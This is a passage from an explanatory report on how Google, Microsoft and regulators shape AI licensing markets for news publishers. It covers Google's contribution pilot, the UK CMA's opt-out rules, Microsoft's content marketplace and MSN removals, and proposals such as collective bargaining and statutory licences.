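The News AI pilot began in December 2025 with partners including The Washington Post and the Guardian. The Financial Times had joined by February, according to *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2026). In exchange for taking part, publishers get promotion in AI-written article overviews, which, as The Information noted, is valuable when some say they have lost as much as half of their search traffic. But according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*, which relayed a report citing one unnamed source, Google was asking participants in June for broad rights over their content, including for AI training, and those that refused risked losing their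 fees.

It is unclear why Google would ask for this permission if it is right that it can train on open web pages for free. Google may want paywalled articles, or protection in case a court disagrees. Brooker reports that in a policy paper the same month, Google defended training on public web data but said deals for "specialised, non-public" content were the most likely to last. A publisher whose articles are all free to read has little such content to offer.

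### Google's contribution pilot

Google's AI contribution pilot pays for ordinary web pages that help it answer questions. Barry Schwartz, who edits Search Engine Roundtable, noticed the pilot in April 2026 in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners. By late September, Google was paying about 100 publishers, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*.

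Google's pilot pays admitted publishers when their content "contributes significantly" to an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode (Google's conversational search) or the Gemini chatbot. *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the help document, which limits payment to content that influences the answer while the model is generating it. Publishers can leave the pilot at any time.

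If the Ohio newspaper joined, its pay for the hospital story would depend on how Google used it in each answer. The newspaper would qualify if Google gave the model the story before the model wrote that the maternity ward would close in March, and if Google judged the contribution significant. It would earn nothing if the model wrote the answer from other sources and Google used the story only to confirm the date. A link that Google added afterwards would also earn nothing, even if readers saw the newspaper's name.

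This rule fits awkwardly with Carter's testimony. Under the pilot, visible credit is neither required nor enough for a page to qualify. That is a sensible way to pay for influence, but the newspaper can't see which of its pages influenced an answer because the dashboard shows only its monthly earnings. According to *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), participants find those totals hard to track from month to month.

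The payments vary widely. One early participant earns more than $1 million a year, while another publisher received $50,000 to $60,000 in its first few months. Some smaller sites received less than $1,000 over several months, according to reporting by The Information quoted in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026). For several small and medium-sized sites, the payments were less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue.

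Schwartz's headline applies that last figure to the whole pilot, but Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, points out that it is only the bottom of the range. Niche sites with loyal readers, such as those covering anime and gaming, tend to earn more. Google has not explained why, but perhaps it can find fewer substitutes for them.

The pilot is good evidence that Google sees some commercial or political value in paying for grounding, but it does not yet involve much money compared with direct deals. Even if all 100 publishers earned $1 million a year, and most of them clearly earn less, Google would spend about as much in total as OpenAI and Meta may be paying News Corp.

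Google calls the pilot an early test of how best to reward high-quality content, but critics told Davies and Guaglione that it looked more like "a legal fig leaf". It has appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones. Rijo reports that several larger publishers have refused to join, hoping for a better offer. They can wait longer than the Ohio newspaper can, but their refusal will put pressure on Google only if its answers are worse without their content.

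### Why Google's free access matters to other buyers

Google uses Googlebot to collect pages for both search results and AI features. A publisher that blocks it disappears from Google Search, so almost none do. A separate control, Google-Extended, lets publishers keep their work out of training for future Gemini models and out of grounding in the Gemini app. It does not cover AI Overviews.

Until June 2026, a publisher that wanted to stay in Google search but out of AI Overviews had to tell Google not to show any text from its pages, which also removed the text from ordinary results. In 2019, Google executive Kent Walker warned that showing only titles, web addresses and thumbnails would cut clicks by 45%, according to Digiday.

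Other AI companies may have to pay for articles that Google can use for free. The Ohio newspaper can block the start-up's crawler without losing readers from Google, then offer the start-up a licence at half a cent per use. But Google, the start-up's largest competitor, can answer the same question about the maternity ward from the copy it collected for search, and it pays nothing unless the newspaper is in the pilot.

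An AI start-up also can't gain an advantage over Google by paying for a newspaper's open pages. A streaming service may pay more for a film that no rival can show, but the newspaper can't offer the start-up exclusive use of those pages while Google is using them. Paywalled archives and private data are easier to sell because a publisher can withhold them from Google too.

OpenAI and Meta signed large direct deals while Google had this advantage, so its effect has limits. But the advantage gives any AI company a reasonable argument for a lower price. Paul Bannister told Digiday that publishers could expose Google's power by blocking all other AI companies, "a long game" that might eventually push Google into concessions. Meanwhile, publishers would be turning away the companies most likely to buy from them.

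### What regulators have required

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest in addressing this problem. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for its conduct. On 3 June the CMA ordered Google to provide a separate opt-out for AI Overviews, which Google's Sulina Connal had called a "huge engineering project" in February, as Tobitt reported.

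The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers withhold content it collected for search from both training and grounding in its generative AI. Google may not punish publishers that refuse by ranking them lower in ordinary results. It also may not get around a refusal, for example by paying another company to crawl the site, but it can still use open-source datasets that contain the same articles. It doesn't have to remove content its models have already been trained on.

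The order also requires Google to attribute publishers' content clearly in its AI search results and to tell publishers how users engage with it. According to the CMA, Google has nine months, until early March 2027, to make all the changes and must report on its compliance every six months during the first year.

Control over individual pages and folders may matter most to marketplaces. A British newspaper could let Google's AI use its football scores, which are easy to replace, but withhold its investigations and offer them to other AI companies. The BBC, Cloudflare, the Daily Mail's owner DMG Media and the News/Media Alliance were among those that told the CMA that more detailed controls would help content marketplaces or further licensing. Google objected that page-level controls would require constant recrawling. The CMA had seen no evidence of this and required the controls, but it did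 not require separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

The CMA also refused to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. Supporters argued that separate crawlers would let publishers see what each one took and check that Google was complying. Google called separation an extreme remedy. The CMA found that improved controls would probably achieve the same aim at a much lower cost, partly because small costs for each website would add up across the web. Microsoft also thought separation would be disproportionate, even though its marketplace might benefit if publishers could withhold more from Google. It may not have wanted the same rule to apply to its own search engine, Bing.

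Google began testing an opt-out switch for whole sites in June. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says that sites that use it receive no traffic from AI search features. Opting out is risky because Google can answer from another site's report and link to that instead. A newspaper that opted out would gain bargaining power only if the answer became noticeably worse or other publishers also opted out.

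The order covers AI answers shown to users in the UK, so it does little for a newspaper in Ohio unless Google offers the same controls elsewhere. It also doesn't require Google to pay anyone. Some publishers and the consumer group Which? wanted the CMA to move faster on fair terms, and the CMA promised further work if publishers still couldn't secure a fair exchange.

The European Commission had not publicly reached that stage. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into whether Google was imposing unfair terms on publishers and "placing rival AI models developers at a disadvantage", as competition chief Teresa Ribera put it, the German broadcaster DW reported. Google replied that the complaint behind the case risked "stifling innovation", according to heise's *EU opens proceedings against Google*. In February the European Publishers Council also filed a formal complaint about AI Overviews,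 according to PYMNTS's *Google Faces EU Antitrust Challenge From Publishers Over AI* (2026).

The investigation has no legal deadline, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a decision. Digital Watch's *Google faces renewed EU scrutiny over AI competition* reports that the Commission has separately proposed making Google share search data with competitors on fair terms. The data might help a rival find the right newspaper article, but the rival would still need to decide whether to pay for it.

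Chapell told Digiday in February that some separation of search from AI and some payment for premium content were both "inevitable". He worried that this might take three to five years and that many publishers would not last that long.

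## What do publishers fear from marketplaces run by technology companies?

Publishers fear becoming dependent on a marketplace whose owner can then pay them less, drop them or favour its own products. Microsoft's marketplace is too small to have that power yet, so most of these fears are about what would happen if it succeeded. But two problems already exist. Microsoft both buys content on the marketplace and calculates what buyers owe, and most small publishers are still not on it.

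### Dependence on a gatekeeper

David Buttle, who works for the coalition SPUR, told Digiday in February 2026 that if Microsoft became a gatekeeper, it would face "immense" temptation and shareholder pressure to use its position in ways that hurt publishers. He was thinking of Google, whose power over publishers grew over decades in what he called "death-by-a-thousand-cuts". He argued that Google could not have treated publishers as it has with AI Overviews if they had had other ways to distribute their work. Buttle has an interest in the matter because SPUR wants publishers to have more say over the market's rules.

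Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya describe a similar trap, which they call a "double bind", in *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths* (2026), a report for the Open Markets Institute, a US group that campaigns against monopolies. AI products take readers away from publishers, who then need licensing income to make up for the loss, but the companies behind those products increasingly control the licensing as well. Radsch and Montoya held more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, other creators and licensing start-ups, according to the institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*.

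Radsch wrote in her Brookings article that this could happen without bad intent. Publishers would adapt their systems to one company's standards and find it hard to leave, while the company learned much more than they did about the demand for their work. Google and Microsoft both donate to Brookings, but Radsch's argument does not favour them.

Most of the evidence about lost readers concerns companies that don't run marketplaces. Google once crawled about two pages for every reader it sent to a publisher, and now crawls at least 13, Radsch said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026). OpenAI crawls about 1,700 pages for every reader it sends, and Anthropic about 73,000, according to Digital Content Next. The double bind fits Google's contribution pilot better than Microsoft's marketplace, because Google both answers the questions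 that used to bring publishers readers and decides what to pay for the answers.

Microsoft, however, is partly responsible for publishers' loss of readers. It was an early investor in OpenAI, it supplies web pages to ChatGPT, and its own records show that users click through to newspapers far less often from Copilot than from Bing. But Copilot is much less popular than ChatGPT, so publishers have probably lost fewer readers to it.

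A marketplace with about eight publishers and one known outside buyer is too small to trap a publisher. If the Ohio newspaper joined tomorrow and left a year later, it might lose a few dollars a month. But Radsch argues that publishers need to act before they depend on the marketplace, because prices, fees and rules will be hard to change once everyone is used to them. Publishers gave search engines free access when they welcomed the traffic, and had little bargaining power by the time it began to fall.

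The same worry applies to Cloudflare, which handles about a fifth of global internet traffic, by Radsch's estimate. Publishers have been grateful for its help. Justin Wohl, a former chief revenue officer of Salon, spoke to Digiday in October 2025 of "a collective deference to Cloudflare" for fighting AI crawlers. But the Open Markets Institute's *Joint White Paper Plots Sustainable Path for AI, Cloudflare, and the Future* warns that, without public oversight, a few infrastructure companies could become new chokepoints for access to journalism. Cloudflare has no popular chatbot, so it has less reason than Microsoft to keep article prices low, but it could still decide which crawlers get through and what share of the payments to keep.

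### Microsoft as operator, buyer and distributor

Microsoft runs the marketplace and also buys from it for Copilot. It distributes news too, through Bing and its news portal, MSN. In *On Neutral Ground*, a May 2026 opinion article, Kohl argues, "The entity doing the accounting cannot also be a buyer." He mainly objects to Microsoft's plan to pay for "demonstrated value", because Microsoft would define the value, measure it and pay for it.

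If the Ohio newspaper charged more than the radio station for its report on the maternity ward, any buyer would be tempted to use the station's instead. Microsoft, unlike Yahoo, could also change the formula used to value the newspaper's contribution. There is no evidence that Microsoft has done this, and publishers currently have no public way to find out.

The arrangement should also worry Microsoft's competitors. To charge an AI company for each use, the marketplace has to record what that company's product uses, and Microsoft could learn from those records which subjects its rival's users ask about. An AI company might prefer to pay a little more to a seller that doesn't compete with it. Microsoft could reassure both sides by letting an independent company keep the records, but it has not announced plans to do so.

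Microsoft also appears to buy journalism outside its marketplace. In July 2026 it agreed to pay Nine Entertainment, which publishes The Sydney Morning Herald and The Age, an undisclosed sum to show headlines, snippets and summaries from Nine's newspapers in Copilot, according to AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026). If Microsoft pays large groups under separate contracts, smaller publishers can't tell whether the marketplace price is good.

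Kohl wants the industry to create a member-owned organisation that would count uses and pass on payments. His models are ASCAP, which belongs to its members, and the US bank transfer network, whose operator is owned by banks. He doesn't think venture-backed start-ups are a safe alternative, because their investors will eventually want to sell them, probably to the same large technology companies.

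He is right that Microsoft should not be the only one checking its own bills. But an organisation owned by its members can still favour them. ASCAP belongs to the sellers, and it has operated under a US antitrust settlement since 1941 because the government feared it would abuse its power over buyers. AI companies would have similar doubts about a system owned by publishers. The bank network is a better model because every bank both sends and receives money, but few companies both sell news and build chatbots. AI companies and publishers would probably have to own a neutral payment system jointly or pay an outside auditor.

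### What happened to publishers on MSN

In August 2026, several independent publishers said that MSN, which Microsoft controls, had removed them without notice (Brooker, 2026, *MSN removes publishers from platform without notice*).

One was Gadget Review, a technology site that had been on MSN for two years. Its traffic from MSN peaked in August 2025 at up to two million page views a day, 98% of the site's total. By June 2026 MSN brought it at most 50,000 a day. That fell from 26,000 on 24 July to 8,000 the next day, then averaged about 4,000 until MSN removed the site at the beginning of August. Gadget Review learned of the removal from Simple Feed, the company that distributed its articles to MSN.

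Its founder, Christen da Costa, had already found other sources of readers and did not expect to lose much revenue. "It's their platform; they can do what they like," he told Brooker. Another publisher lost half its traffic after MSN removed it in some countries but not others. The publisher thought a technical problem with its profile might be to blame, but MSN said only that it was reviewing its "content portfolio". The publisher called this "death by algorithm", because nobody seemed able to reverse the decision.

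Microsoft replied that it regularly reviews its partners for business, quality and operational reasons. It may have had good reasons to remove Gadget Review, which had used listicles and slideshows to appeal to MSN's algorithm. Bro Bible, another site that MSN removed, objected that it did a lot of original reporting. Da Costa thought Microsoft was moving towards larger brands. Over the past year, MSN has grown into a leading source of online income for two of them, Hello! and the Daily Star.

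A marketplace operator has less reason than MSN to remove small publishers, because it can list another newspaper at little cost and let buyers decide what to use. MSN has limited space on its pages, and each article it shows draws readers' attention from others. MSN's removals came to light through publishers' complaints, and there is no public count of how many publishers it dropped or added.

Nikhil Kolar of Microsoft wants the company's marketplace to use the same kind of click-to-sign contract as MSN, so publishers can reasonably ask whether it will also let Microsoft drop them without explanation. When MSN dropped Gadget Review, the site could look for readers on Reddit and Google, but a newspaper dropped from a successful marketplace might have no other way to reach the same AI companies. Before joining, a publisher should ask for a notice period, written reasons and someone to appeal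 to.

### Publishers left outside

The more immediate problem for small publishers is getting in. Microsoft invited the first eight publishers itself. At the end of 2025, executives at a few companies outside the group said that Microsoft had not answered their approaches, according to Digiday's *Publishers rate Big Tech's AI licensing deals*. The members liked dealing with one person, vice-president Tim Frank, but he could not have replied to thousands of newspapers by himself.

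This may not be deliberate exclusion. Microsoft held hundreds of meetings with publishers that year, and Kolar had planned to add members slowly. OpenAI also left many publishers' messages unanswered, and publishers called Anthropic "totally unresponsive". But a year later the pilot has hardly grown, and the effect on the income of newspapers that get no reply is the same whatever the reason.

Radsch and Montoya found that local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and indigenous media, and publishers in languages other than English were largely missing from AI licensing. Madhav Chinnappa, who worked at Google for more than a decade, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seemed to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, an approach that would almost always exclude a newspaper serving a linguistic minority.

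The gap affects users too. A Spanish-language weekly in Ohio might be the only publication to report that the next-nearest maternity ward has no interpreters at night. A chatbot that used only the licensed work of large English-language publishers could give a Spanish-speaking woman a fluent answer that left out what she most needed to know. Radsch cites a study for the European Parliament that found a similar danger in voluntary licensing generally, because AI companies make selective deals and end up with biased and incomplete collections.

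Mark Lemley, a copyright scholar at Stanford, is more hopeful. He told The European, in *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, that companies using retrieval "may need to license content from all news sources". The same article includes the opposite prediction, that AI companies would remove smaller publishers' work instead of negotiating. Both could be right, because a search product that claims to cover the whole web needs small newspapers, while a shopping assistant can do without them.

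Radsch proposes rules that would require licensing schemes to include local and independent media. She compares them to "must carry" laws, which make cable companies carry local television stations. Unlike a station, which gets an audience once it is on cable, a newspaper in a marketplace earns nothing there until somebody buys its content, so the rules would have to cover payment as well as membership. Independent marketplaces and collectives already admit small publishers, and their experience suggests that joining is easier than getting paid.

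### Low prices now, higher fees later

Publishers also worry that the first prices, some of them very low, will become the norm. People Inc. receives at least $16 million a year from OpenAI, according to Digital Content Next. At Cloudflare's minimum of $0.001 a page, AI companies would have to fetch 16 billion People Inc. pages a year to match that amount.

AI companies can cite a marketplace's low prices when they negotiate direct deals and in court. Some publishers are already setting prices with lawsuits in mind. Trusted Media Brands uses TollBit and Cloudflare to put up barriers to crawlers. Its Jacob Salamon told Digiday in October 2025 that established rates would strengthen the company's claim if a court ruled against AI companies that had bypassed those barriers. By the same logic, a rate of a tenth of a cent would support only a very small claim.

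Radsch goes further and warns that publishers who treat today's deals as final may give up much larger claims that courts have yet to decide. Whether they do depends on the contract. A licence for future grounding does not have to settle a dispute over past training, and USA Today Co. was already in Microsoft's marketplace when it sued OpenAI. A small publisher that accepts a standard contract with one click may have no lawyer to notice a clause giving up past claims, so it should look for one itself.

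Fees are a separate worry. In the Capitol Forum call, Radsch compared a 30% take rate to the fees Apple and Google have charged in their app stores, which she regards as the kind a monopolist can charge. She also mentioned ProRata's 50%. That rate isn't quite comparable, because ProRata builds the search product and pays to run it, whereas a marketplace may only connect a buyer with a seller. TollBit charges publishers nothing, and Microsoft said in April that it would take no cut.

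Microsoft has not publicly committed to keeping that policy permanently. How much it could charge later would depend on what publishers could earn elsewhere. Suppose the Ohio newspaper earned $400 a month in Microsoft's marketplace. If it could earn $350 through a rival, Microsoft could keep up to $50, or 12.5%, before the newspaper would do better to leave. If it could earn only $50 elsewhere, Microsoft could keep up to 87.5%. A free marketplace can therefore become expensive if its rivals close or fail to attract buyers, even if its service doesn't change.

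### Why publishers rate Microsoft highly

Despite these worries, publishers viewed Microsoft more favourably than any other technology company in Digiday's scorecard. Digiday asked eight publishers about the companies' behaviour in 2025 and converted their answers into scores out of ten. A high score for traffic impact means a company was taking few readers away from publishers.

| Company | Willingness to pay | Transparency | Traffic impact | Crawler behaviour | Overall |
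|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| ProRata | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Meta | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Amazon | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Google | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One executive called Microsoft "the high bar for collaboration". Publishers liked its message that they deserved payment, and members of its pilot felt they were designing the marketplace together. But Digiday noted that the bar had been very low and that publishers weren't entirely sure what Microsoft wanted. An executive had told Digiday in October that Microsoft hoped to run the entire global information marketplace for AI.

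The overall marks are simple averages, rounded to whole numbers. Microsoft ranks first because of its mark for traffic impact, where it scored 9 and OpenAI scored 5. Without that category, ProRata would lead with 8, and Microsoft and OpenAI would tie at about 7.7. Microsoft's traffic mark was high partly because too few people used Copilot for it to do much damage, so the mark could fall if more people started to use it.

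The scorecard also covers only eight publishers, and Digiday described it as its own reading of the mood. It is better evidence of how Microsoft treated the publishers it had chosen than of how it would treat thousands of others once it no longer needed to win them over. High marks may also not last, as Gadget Review might have given MSN one in August 2025.

Microsoft also responds that publishers keep ownership of their work and set their own terms. Ownership would let the Ohio newspaper leave with its whole archive and offer it elsewhere the next day. But it couldn't take the buyers with it, and the right to set a price is worth little if Copilot can use a cheaper source. Having somewhere else to sell protects publishers more than these rights do.

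### Competition and collective bargaining

Buttle thinks several marketplaces should compete, which is why many publishers welcomed Amazon's plan. As the fee example shows, a good rival limits what Microsoft can charge even if most publishers never switch to it. But Amazon does not appear to have opened its marketplace, and larger companies can buy the start-ups, as Cloudflare did with Human Native.

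Competition also requires buyers to use more than one marketplace. If most AI developers bought articles from their cloud provider, a publisher would have to join Microsoft's marketplace to reach Azure customers and Amazon's to reach AWS customers, and the two marketplaces would compete little with each other. To prevent this, Radsch would ban exclusive arrangements and stop large technology companies from tying their services together. She would also treat cloud computing as a public utility, a much bigger change than most publishers have asked for.

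Adding marketplaces does not add buyers. ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) argues that only a few large AI companies will probably be able to afford the best data. If licensing costs drove smaller competitors out of business, publishers would find the same few buyers in every marketplace. Payment by use should reduce this risk, since a small company would pay little at first, but large flat-fee contracts could increase it.

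Publishers can gain some power by negotiating together. In October 2026 they jointly opposed new commercial terms from Meta that affected how it could use their content, and Meta postponed the change by a month (Guaglione, 2026, *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback*). Meta said it would use the extra time to explain the terms, so publishers had won only a delay. But in Denmark, where almost the whole news industry negotiates as one, many technology companies have declined voluntary mediation or arbitration.

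Governments can make it harder for AI companies to refuse to bargain with publishers. Radsch points to Australia and Canada, whose laws pushed platforms to do so. Google agreed to pay Canadian news organisations C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. An AI company could likewise leave a country's newspapers out of its answers, though it could then tell users less about that country. Radsch also wants US lawmakers to remove the antitrust risk for publishers that bargain together.

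Publishers could bargain collectively over marketplace rules as well as payments. They could ask Microsoft for independent audits, notice before removal and a limit on future fees. Publishers in the pilot are in the best position to ask, because Microsoft needs well-known names while it looks for buyers. They have less reason to use that influence to help the Ohio newspaper, which would compete with them for the same payments.

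### Disclosure, compulsory licences or consent

Radsch and Montoya want the law to require companies to disclose deal terms, pricing methods and how they use publishers' data. If Microsoft had to publish what it paid Nine, the Ohio newspaper could compare that with its own offer. Disclosure would also show the difference between what Microsoft paid to use an article in Copilot and what other buyers paid. But it might also hurt publishers, since every AI company would learn the lowest price any publisher had accepted.

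A statutory licence would protect weak sellers more directly. It would let AI developers use published work without asking, but require them to pay royalties set by a regulator. Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, recommended this for AI training in *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), a study he wrote for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. He used an economic model to compare the effects on society of four policies: letting AI companies train for free, letting them do so unless an owner objects, leaving licences to the market, and statutory licensing.

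PYMNTS quotes Peukert as concluding that a voluntary market would suffer from "high clearance costs and too little available training data". Finding and negotiating with every owner is expensive, and some owners will refuse. Free use would provide plenty of data today but discourage people from producing new work. A statutory licence is meant to avoid both problems by giving developers access and creators an income.

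The Ohio newspaper would gain a lot from this. It would not need an invitation, a lawyer or a buyer willing to choose it, and no marketplace operator could pay it less than the official rate. News Corp might lose, because it can earn more by threatening to withhold its work. Every publisher, including any that objects to AI altogether, would lose the power to refuse. If the regulator set the rate too low, publishers could not sell elsewhere.

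In March 2026, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for AI companies to get permission before training on copyrighted work, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026), and urged the UK government to rule out an exception that would allow commercial training unless owners opted out. The government had favoured such an exception in late 2024, until the creative industries overwhelmingly rejected it, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). The committee also wants a law requiring developers to disclose their training data, and a licensing market that is "fair and inclusive", in the words of the Copyright Agency's *House of Lords report warns of dangers of unpaid use of content* (2026).

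Radsch describes Peukert's and the Lords' findings as strikingly close to her own. They agree that unpaid use threatens the supply of new work, but their remedies conflict. The Lords would protect an owner's right to refuse, which is one reason Peukert expects a voluntary market to leave AI companies short of data. That right is most useful to publishers whose work AI companies would miss, while a guaranteed payment may be worth more to a newspaper they have never tried to license.

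Peukert's study isn't European Parliament policy, either. On 10 March 2026, members voted by 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution on copyright and AI (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). In it they opposed any scheme that would give AI companies a global licence for training in return for a flat-rate payment (European Parliament, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*). A royalty need not be a flat rate, but the vote suggests that members did not want AI companies to be able to pay instead of asking permission.

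Radsch proposes a compromise in which the statutory licence would apply by default and publishers could opt out to make their own deals. The Ohio newspaper could stay in and collect the royalty, while News Corp opted out and negotiated. This would preserve consent, but if the publishers with the most valuable archives all opted out, the problem Peukert wanted to solve would return. A higher royalty would persuade more of them to stay, but small AI companies would find it harder to afford.

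In the United States, only Congress could create such a licence, because copyright is federal law. The licence would also have to cover grounding, which is what marketplaces mainly sell. Peukert's proposal concerns training, so even if Congress adopted it in full, Microsoft could still decide which newspapers to admit to its marketplace and how to measure what Copilot owed them.
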